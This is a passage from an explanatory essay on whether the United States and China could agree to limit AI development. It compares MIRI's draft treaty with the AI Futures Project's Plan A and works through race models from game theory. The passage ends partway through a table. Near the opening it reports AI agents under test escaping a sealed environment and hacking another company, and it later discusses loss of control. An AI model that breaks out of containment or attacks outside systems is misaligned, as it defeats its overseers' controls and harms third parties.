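# Whether rival states could agree to limit AI development

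## What limits are proposed and whose agreement they need

An international limit on AI development is a rule between governments about which AI systems anyone may build, or how much computing may go into building them. No such rule exists, and until recently mostly a small circle of researchers cared whether rival states could agree on one. The question became a practical one in 2026. In July, AI agents being tested by the American company OpenAI broke out of their sealed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, treats the episode as a real loss of control in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded later that month. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI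 development, as Hamamoto (2026) recounts in *What Is AI 2040?*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though since September 2026 the US government has also used the word much more loosely, as its name for AI in general. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI, and training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A development limit restricts what developers may build or how much compute they may use to build it, whereas a rule on use restricts only what people do with the result. Buy-in is a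 state's willingness to sign, ratify and comply with a development limit, and to keep supporting it.

Two groups have described in detail what states would be agreeing to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an article-by-article draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. *AI 2040*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about a deal between the United States and China. The group calls the deal Plan A.

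### A ladder of commitments

Governments can cooperate on AI in several ways, each more demanding than the last. The least demanding is talking. Next is notifying one another of incidents, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, which requires a government to give up some secrecy and accept some embarrassment. The US-Chinese summit diplomacy of 2026 got about this far. Restricting uses of AI demands more, since a state has to forgo something it could otherwise do. Limiting development demands the most, and both MIRI's draft and Plan A propose this.

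The largest step is from restricting uses to limiting development. Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a case where states banned a weapon in advance, but the protocol only forbids states to employ or transfer lasers designed to blind people, so a laboratory may still test one. If the other side cheats, a state that has only given up a use can resume it quickly because it still has the capability. Under a development limit, the state would have to build the capability first, and it might learn of the cheating too late to catch up.

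States have accepted limits this demanding before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships to meet it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In both cases, the parties already had the weapons and agreed to have fewer or smaller ones. A limit on superintelligence would instead stop everyone from building something that does not yet exist and whose value and danger can only be forecast.

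Some critics of the most demanding proposals are comfortable with more modest ones. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, attacks Plan A at length but does not think cooperation with China is impossible. He mentions reciprocal notifications, crisis hotlines, common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities and managed access to declared civilian computing clusters.

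### What counts as agreement

Signing an agreement is easier than the steps that follow. A state must then ratify it, which for a treaty in the United States takes two thirds of the Senate. The state must also comply, and with AI this means making private companies comply too, since they do most of the building. And it must keep supporting the agreement through changes of government and disputes over other issues. Some arms control agreements got through the early stages and failed later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, cites the START and New START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons. They held for a few decades, were suspended over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. He says the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation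 of Nuclear Weapons and later built nuclear weapons.

"Feasible" can also mean several things. A limit may be technically possible, meaning that inspectors could tell whether a data centre was obeying it. It may be in the interest of the states concerned, meaning that each does better inside the agreement than outside. Or it may be politically attainable, meaning that actual leaders would adopt it, given the voters, parties and companies they have. None of these guarantees the others. Scher and colleagues think that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into force today, but they say in the same abstract that the political will for it does not exist. Alexander argues from interest that China would accept, since it is trying to catch up with the leader and an enforced tie would suit it. That gives Beijing a reason to agree, but it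 is not a prediction that Beijing will. Friedman complains, as his title suggests, that Plan A treats governments' ability to see and count data centres as though it settled what they will agree to.

The phrase "small elite coalition" also has two unrelated meanings. It can mean a few powerful states, as in the MIRI draft, where the governing council starts with two members. It can also mean a few officials, experts and companies inside states, such as the AI employees who signed the letter of July 2026. A pact can be narrow in one sense and broad in the other. For example, two governments might act after years of public debate, or a hundred might sign a text that only their specialists had read. A statement from late 2025 addresses the need for support within countries. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the public, signed its call to prohibit superintelligence until there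 is both scientific consensus that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in".

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft, which dates from November 2025, would hold back superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially for decades. Its authors' main worry is misalignment, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from what people want and which become capable enough to act on them. Their chief instrument is a set of ceilings on training compute:

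| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10²² FLOP and the relevant ban | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

To get approval, a developer submits its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before training begins. Exceptions may permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

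These ceilings are lower than the amount of compute developers were already using to train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are several times the limit, and neither model was the largest of its day. Scher and colleagues call their limits guesses and set them low deliberately, because nobody knows at what scale training would produce dangerous abilities, and setting the limits too high could be an irreversible mistake.

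To enforce the ceilings, the draft bans any unmonitored cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at their rated speed, so a cluster of the permitted size would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if it ran flawlessly, and four years at a more realistic half speed. That is a decent barrier to training a new model, but a weaker one to further training of existing models, where the same cluster would pass the 10²³ FLOP ceiling in about five months at half speed.

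Compute ceilings alone would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the reporting threshold. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Parties would prohibit work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade inspection, and monitored training could use only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it practicable here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and governments could track them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

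The United States and China hold the power in the agreement. They are the founding members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each can veto what the agreement's technical body does. The technical body's director can tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states may join the agreement, and some may later join the council or sit in on its debates. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement has to extend beyond these two countries because a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a US-Chinese pause without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

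States that stay out could not own or operate AI chips, or the plants that make them, if those could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would apply export controls to non-members, then sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort would disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Inducements to join would include security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could take part without signing, as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty.

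MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. The draft includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds the more demanding parts as political will grows. MIRI acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, both countries would forgo useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would take losses. As of mid-2025, it judged that neither government was worried enough to accept those sacrifices. It hopes that leaders who came to see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as real would act on it. Almost everything political in the proposal depends on that change of mind, which a well-drafted text can prepare for but not bring about.

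### Plan A

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto, a Japanese consultant who has read the full document, sets out the steps. The United States proposes cooperation in 2029 and China accepts. All new training stops for the rest of that year, while companies keep running their existing models. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: buy time, make research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the parties stop raising its capabilities while scientists work on making it trustworthy. A careful advance to superintelligence begins in 2040.

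The deal starts with an inventory of chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent declare them, and within a year so does every company holding more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100s. Kokotajlo estimates that around 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Alexander gives a figure for a slightly different quantity, saying that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips then operate in facilities that the other side may audit. Inspectors would work out how far to trust the remainder. The deal's designers assume some cheating and try to make a small hidden stock useless in a race against the declared one.

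Plan A includes an unusual provision in case the agreement collapses. Compute would keep growing during the agreement, so if the parties fell out after some years, they would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute, and the race would be that much faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants the compute added after the deal to be destructible. One way is to give each side a kill switch for each of the other's new data centres. Another is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking anyone's homeland. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. Friedman objects that Mongolia and Canada are sovereign states with views of their own, and that valuable, deliberately exposed machines might tempt a nervous government to seize or destroy them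 during a false alarm. Later presentation of the plan favours the switches over the foreign sites. A one-page summary for policymakers, which the AI Futures Project added in September 2026, mentions self-destruct switches on data centres as the means of keeping progress reversible.

Other countries join later in the scenario, and by the end of 2029 most of the world belongs to what is by then called the Consortium. Kokotajlo says the agreement should ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. According to Hamamoto, the parties divide compute and robots, with 35 per cent going to the United States, 20 per cent to China and 45 per cent to the rest of the world. But Alexander, speaking only for himself, expects the other countries to be observers with hardly a vote, and he calls their inclusion a nice gesture that the plan doesn't strictly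 need.

The interview with 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 per cent. Hamamoto cites a range of 3 to 15 per cent from a supplement to the scenario, where five authors gave separate estimates. The looser wording of the interview may account for some of the gap. All five thought a near-full-speed race was more likely, at 25 to 50 per cent. These are personal judgements by people who favour the plan, and Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. When Axios reported the release in *First look*, he said that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

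In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious regulation at home. The AI Futures Project began to reconsider this order in August, suggesting that it may be better to slow American companies by domestic law first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that slower American progress would slow them too. The plan would then need the consent of Congress, the White House and the American companies before it needed Beijing's.

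### Where the two proposals part

Both proposals start with an agreement between Washington and Beijing, rely on counting chips and assume that the two governments distrust each other. They differ on what to limit. MIRI's proposal would cap the compute used in a training run and restrict research. Plan A would slow software progress and let hardware grow, on the reasoning that governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that total compute in this scenario rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, all of it available to drive an explosion in AI capabilities if the deal fails. Plan A relies on kill switches to prevent this, so its safety depends heavily on whether they would work when needed.

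Plan A and MIRI's draft take opposite positions on openness. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public so that outsiders could check it. One reader of the announcement objected that the published research might include an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controlling large data centres would no longer matter. Replying for the AI Futures Project, a co-author said that restricting what researchers may tell each other would have benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules if there were the political will for them. He also said that a full shutdown, which the scenario includes as "Plan S" and which is similar in spirit to MIRI's draft, might even be better than Plan A.

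The proposed limits depend heavily on how long a US-Chinese agreement could last. Plan A expects any pause to break down eventually, so it would use the time quickly, with powerful but contained AI systems doing much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that anyone can count on solving the safety problem quickly, with or without AI assistance, and would rather prepare for a long halt. Their proposal needs governments to stay committed, possibly through several changes of leadership, while a valuable technology stands still. Plan A asks for perhaps a decade and offers explosive economic growth during that time, but a state would have to open its research to rivals and give one of them the power to switch off its newest data centres.

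The proposals also differ in what happens when the two governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a proposed change fails without consensus on the council, and the existing cap stands. Plan A has no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and in Alexander's description both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same time and the same rate. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this half of a deal because it contains no real procedures for making decisions. This lack matters more for Plan A than it would for a permanent ban, because someone has to decide when to raise the ceiling, and a government that expects to pull ahead at the next level has a motive to push for raising it early.

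## When a rival state gains by joining

MIRI's draft and Plan A both assume that Washington and Beijing could come to prefer limiting AI to racing for it. Many people who think superintelligence is dangerous doubt this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher. In his view, any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also want it first. Each side would have a strong motive for breakout (advancing its AI in breach of the agreement) and would expect the same of the other.

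The objection has four premises:

1. The state that gets superintelligence first gains a large and perhaps permanent advantage over the others.
2. Racing adds some risk of catastrophe, but not enough to outweigh that advantage.
3. A state that races against a rival that holds back will probably win, and a state that holds back against a rival that races will probably lose.
4. No authority stands above states that could make them keep a promise.

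It follows that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a signed limit would change nothing. In much of the literature, this argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work, but the reasoning is much the same for superintelligence. Critics of the argument mostly accept that states act from self-interest, but dispute how much winning is worth and how dangerous racing is.

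### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theorists call the situation in the objection a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates it with the first pair of payoffs below, but rejects it as a description of AI. The second pair comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that superintelligence presents states with an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. (The paper's printed table matches its text only if you read the second player's payoff first.) The numbers are one state's payoffs, and only their ranking matters.

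| This state's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival pauses | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Assurance game, rival pauses | Assurance game, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused. In the assurance game, each state does best by matching its rival. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state can gain by changing course alone, but both states prefer mutual pausing.

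The design of a treaty depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even if it knows its rival will pause, so negotiators would have to change the payoffs with penalties or rewards. In an assurance game, each government only has to be confident enough that the other is pausing, so a treaty could rely mainly on inspection. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do so. But they chose those numbers to illustrate the order of the payoffs, and the two sides of the debate disagree about that order.

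Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence also gives states reasons not to race. In their view, a race makes sense only if superintelligence would let its owner defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. In that case the rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. A technology that could beat the world's strongest armed forces would also threaten its maker's survival if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. A state that understood all this would want to build superintelligence only if it expected someone else to, which makes the situation an assurance game.

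That last condition is easy to meet, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, but that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence because that is the smaller risk.

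Much of the danger comes from haste, and a state whose rival had stopped would have less need to hurry. It might prefer to continue alone, slowly and carefully. A rival that discovered the project might still attack, but the state would be less likely to lose control of its AI, so it would have less reason to pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to escape the dilemma by revising its payoffs. They cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is so dangerous, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Racing and pausing then have the same payoff against a rival that pauses, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still yields 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will pause should race. Their argument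 works only if the payoff of racing alone falls below 3. It might well do so if extinction is much worse than an adversary's victory, a possibility they set aside when they draw up these payoffs.

Whether two rival states are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how the gain from accelerating alone compares with the added danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two equal countries that each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of being first anyway. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which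 is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game if c is larger. For example, if being first is worth 10 more than being second and the cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of being first, accelerating alone gains 2, so the countries are in an assurance game if c is more than 2.

In the post, the philosophy teacher asks how likely catastrophe would have to be to produce an assurance game. The teacher assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, and that a side which builds it alone either wins or dooms everyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. On the post's model, he is right only if doom is no worse than victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad as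 victory is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### A model with a leader and a follower

The United States and China are not equals in AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this gap in its model, while the RAND report and the forum post's main model treat the two sides as equals. The leader is the state with the most capable AI, and the follower is the state trying to catch up. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition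 on superintelligence.

Each state chooses once, to pause or to race. Five quantities determine what it should do:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: the leader's head start | 0 or 0.2 |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much better it is to win than to see the rival win, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled AI, where a safe win is worth 1 | To find |
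| σ | Uncertainty: how loosely the result follows capability | 0.2 |
| s | Safety level: the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. If the winner loses control, both get −C. When W and C are both 1, defeat is worth 0, so catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory.

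If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed by giving up safety, and multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Comparing the payoffs gives the condition for a state to pause when its rival pauses:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

So a state is harder to persuade when the winner's advantage is large, and when its rival would probably win even a slow and safe contest. A similar condition says when a state should pause even though its rival is racing:

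C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · (the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice) − 1

Roussel and colleagues present their results as graphs. The figures here are calculated from their formulas, using the values in the table. B is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75, so racing alone slightly more than doubles a state's odds. At parity, each state has an even chance of winning, and the first condition gives 6.67 × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.76. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

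| State | Lowest C at which it pauses if the rival pauses | Lowest C at which it pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state at parity | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | Any C | 0.70 |
| Follower, gap of 0.2 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Follower, gap of 0.2, W cut to 0.7 | 0.80 | 2.24 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds", three of which occur in the example at parity. In Preemption, where C is below 0.76, both states race and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In Trust, where C is between 0.76 and 2.16, it is an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 2.16, each state would pause whatever the other did.

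With a gap of 0.2, Trust disappears. Below 0.70 both states race. Between 0.70 and 1.57 the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above 1.57 the only stable outcome is for both to pause. People arguing over whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game may therefore be wrong to assume that the two states face the same choice. When one side has a moderate lead, neither label fits every case.

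Even at parity, states in the assurance game may not pause. If C is 1, the same formulas imply that a state should pause only if it is about 70 per cent confident that its rival will. If C is 1.5, 30 per cent confidence is enough. Fear of catastrophe can partly substitute for trust in the rival, so a government that is only moderately worried needs much better inspection than one that is very worried.

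### Why the follower is harder to persuade

In the example, the follower needs to think catastrophe considerably worse than the leader does before it will join. This is because states that pause, in Roussel and colleagues' sense, still develop superintelligence, but with maximum safety, and one of them still wins. The follower wins only 27 per cent of the time if both pause, but 44 per cent if it races alone. The leader can raise its chance from 73 to 85 per cent by racing, which is not worth a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if catastrophe is no worse than defeat. A pause of this kind largely protects the leader's position, and the follower has to accept that it will probably come second.

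Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the follower's threshold from 1.57 to 0.80. In practice, this means making second place more tolerable, for instance by sharing the technology or paying the follower to join. W may also be smaller than advocates of racing suppose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a state slightly ahead could dominate one slightly behind, since it may need to be many steps ahead, and the follower has ways to prevent that. The follower could steal the trained model, because AI companies' security does not currently stop well-resourced state spies, or it could sabotage the leader's data centres. They acknowledge that these arguments are not conclusive. AI might improve security enough to stop theft, and sabotage could start a war. The prospect of theft is also an awkward basis for a treaty, because a follower that expects to catch up by stealing the model has less to fear from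 losing but also less need of an agreement.

An older model supports the idea that a secure leader can show restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the safety precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. When everyone's capabilities are known, the most capable team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the "enmity" between them, up to a maximum of full safety. Enmity runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 1, the leader takes half the possible precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, it takes all of them. The race is most dangerous when it is close, and a follower that catches up during negotiations can make the leader less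 cautious.

The leader would be the harder side to persuade if a pause prevented either side from winning. In the philosophy teacher's model, nobody wins while both sides hold back, so the leader gains nothing from its head start. Suppose the leader has the same 73 per cent chance of winning a race, the winner gains as much as the loser loses, and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. Calculating from the model's assumptions, the follower would prefer a standstill to a race at any level of risk, whereas the leader would prefer to race if the risk of doom were below about 5 per cent. Scott Alexander can therefore reasonably think that an enforced tie would suit China, even though the follower is the reluctant party in Roussel and colleagues' formulas. Beijing is hard to persuade when a pause preserves the leader's advantage, but removing that advantage makes Washington reluctant. For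 slow, safe development of the kind Roussel and colleagues model, the follower's consent is harder to obtain, and negotiators will probably have to offer it something in return.

How close superintelligence seems also affects the threshold for joining. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build it. In their formulas, though, someone always wins, and σ only determines how much luck affects who does. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold at parity rises from 0.76 to 1.59, and the follower's threshold at a gap of 0.2 rises from 1.57 to 3.56. An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach while nobody is sure what it would take to win, but that is also when the danger looks most speculative.

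### What governments believe about the danger

The thresholds in the example look low, since anyone who equates losing control of superintelligence with human extinction would probably set C well above 1.57. But they depend on Roussel and colleagues' assumption that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a government may not believe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that median forecasts of outright extinction are often nearer 5 per cent. If a state thinks that racing carries a 5 per cent risk and still brings the same gain in speed, its threshold rises to about 4.3 at parity, and to about 6.7 if it is a follower with a gap of 0.2. Officials who think the risk is negligible will race no matter how bad they think extinction would be.

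Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. Their evidence includes the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration later that year, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. These are real signs of attention, but a government gives up very little by signing a declaration or setting up an institute. It might do both even if the value it places on C is only a small fraction of what would persuade it to stop developing AI.

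Some of the evidence points the other way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump, from press coverage of September 2026, as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the model's terms, he is claiming that W is close to 1 and leaving out C. The forum post notes that Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" risks in a speech, but its author is unsure how much to read into that. It also cites the heads of American AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the probability of doom at 10 per cent or more and are still building AI. Their statements about risk cannot settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would build whatever others did, or an assurance game in which they do not trust others to stop, because their behaviour fits both equally well.

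The two governments also need roughly the same view of the benefits and dangers. Abraham and colleagues assume they have one, and list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. In the parity example, suppose one state puts C at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The more worried state would pause if its rival did, but the rival would race regardless, so both race. If the more worried state put C at 2.5 instead, it would pause even though its rival kept racing. Persuading only one government that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore achieve nothing, or even help its rival.

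Each government also has to know that the other is worried. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs both common knowledge of the risks and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. Speeches are weak evidence of worry, because a state that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate its own fear.

The objection's claim that a rival will race no matter what is weaker than it sounds. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving many advanced models away. They also cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or public information on investment that China was pursuing such a race. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China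 "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". These two papers are not independent, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote both, one with Rendall, and Dung is also a co-author of the Roussel paper. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues cite, points instead to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is evidence about a company's ambitions more than a government's, but a Chinese company could start a race without Beijing having planned one.

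If China has not decided whether to race, American racing could persuade it to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is ever in that position. A government that races because it assumes it is in a prisoner's dilemma can bring about mutual racing even when both sides would have preferred to pause. This is probably the best practical argument against treating the objection as settled.

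### States over time, and from the inside

Governments make this choice repeatedly, and repetition can make cooperation easier. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues have the two countries choose between caution and acceleration in each of many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Between rounds, both earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. A country that breaks the agreement gains an advantage for one round, after which its rival accelerates permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat can sustain an agreement as long as mutual caution earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The threat is much weaker if AGI could arrive in the next round, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone. A pact might therefore hold for years and then fail when AGI is close.

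The threat also depends on governments caring about those later rounds. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration also competes with the opposing party, on a four-year election cycle, and may make choices that harm the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that countries set the pace for their companies, but the American government has not usually had that much control over its technology firms.

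The people who run a state may gain from something that harms it. One of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers is that whoever controls a superintelligence could overpower everyone else in the same country. They count this as a harm to the state, and for the United States it clearly would be. An official or executive who expected to be in control might see it differently. A commenter on the forum post adds that superintelligence might extend the lives of the people deciding whether to build it, who could die of old age during a long pause. The post's author replies that most government officials do not think in those terms, though company heads might. So a limit can be in a state's interest and still fail because the people who would have to adopt it expect to do better without it. But an official who expects a rival faction to control the system has a personal reason to support a limit.

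### More than two players

The models of a US-Chinese race have two players because, as Roussel and colleagues say, a few actors hold most of the necessary compute and talent. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, citing Armstrong and colleagues, whose model allows any number of teams. In the version of that model where nobody knows anyone's capabilities, enmity is at its maximum and skill counts as much as risk-taking, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. However, more teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners and they are less likely to win against more rivals.

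Armstrong and colleagues also found that, with two teams under the same conditions, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when both know each other's capabilities. Their model doesn't let teams agree to pause, so this result is not an argument against inspecting a pause. It does suggest that inspectors should reveal whether a state is complying without revealing how close it is to winning, because knowing a rival's progress could make the race more reckless if the agreement failed.

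Trust is also harder to maintain among several states. A government that is 90 per cent sure that each of four rivals will comply, and treats their choices as independent, is only 66 per cent sure that all four will. If one cheat were enough to restart the race, that would fall just short of the 70 per cent needed in the parity example when C is 1. The number of states able to cheat is likely to grow during a long pause, as chips and knowledge spread. This is why MIRI's draft would not leave enforcement to a US-Chinese pact alone.

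## How growth prospects change the price of a limit

Roussel and colleagues' model of a leader and a follower holds the gap between the two states fixed, but real gaps widen and narrow. A government deciding whether to accept a development limit will compare where it would stand under the limit with where it expects to stand without one, so two states with identical AI industries today may expect to lose very different amounts under the same limit.

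A state that joins a limit takes an absolute loss, which is the growth it forgoes because its companies don't train better models and nobody gets to use them. It can also take a relative loss if its position against its rivals weakens. A state whose rivals are pulling away would instead improve its position by joining, though it would still give up growth. How much a government cares about growth and position depends on what it wants AI for. A government that mainly wants cheaper medical diagnosis has little reason to mind a rival having better models, but one that thinks it may have to fight that rival will mind a lot.

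### Three ways to share out a limit

Negotiators also have to decide how much each state may have. They could freeze every state at its present level, set the same ceiling for all, or set each state's maximum at a fixed ratio to the others'. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on a training run is a single ceiling, while Plan A's division of compute between the United States, China and the rest of the world is closer to a ratio.

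An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A leader has 100 units of compute and doubles it every year, and a follower has 20. After three years without a limit, the leader has 800. If the follower triples its compute every year, it has 540, narrowing the gap from 5:1 to about 1.5:1. If the follower's compute grows by 50% a year, it has 67.5, widening the gap to about 12:1. The table compares these results with a freeze, a common ceiling of 200 units, and a 5:3 ratio in which the leader may have 200 units and the follower 120.

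| Rule | Leader after three years | Fast-growing follower | Gap | Slow-growing follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
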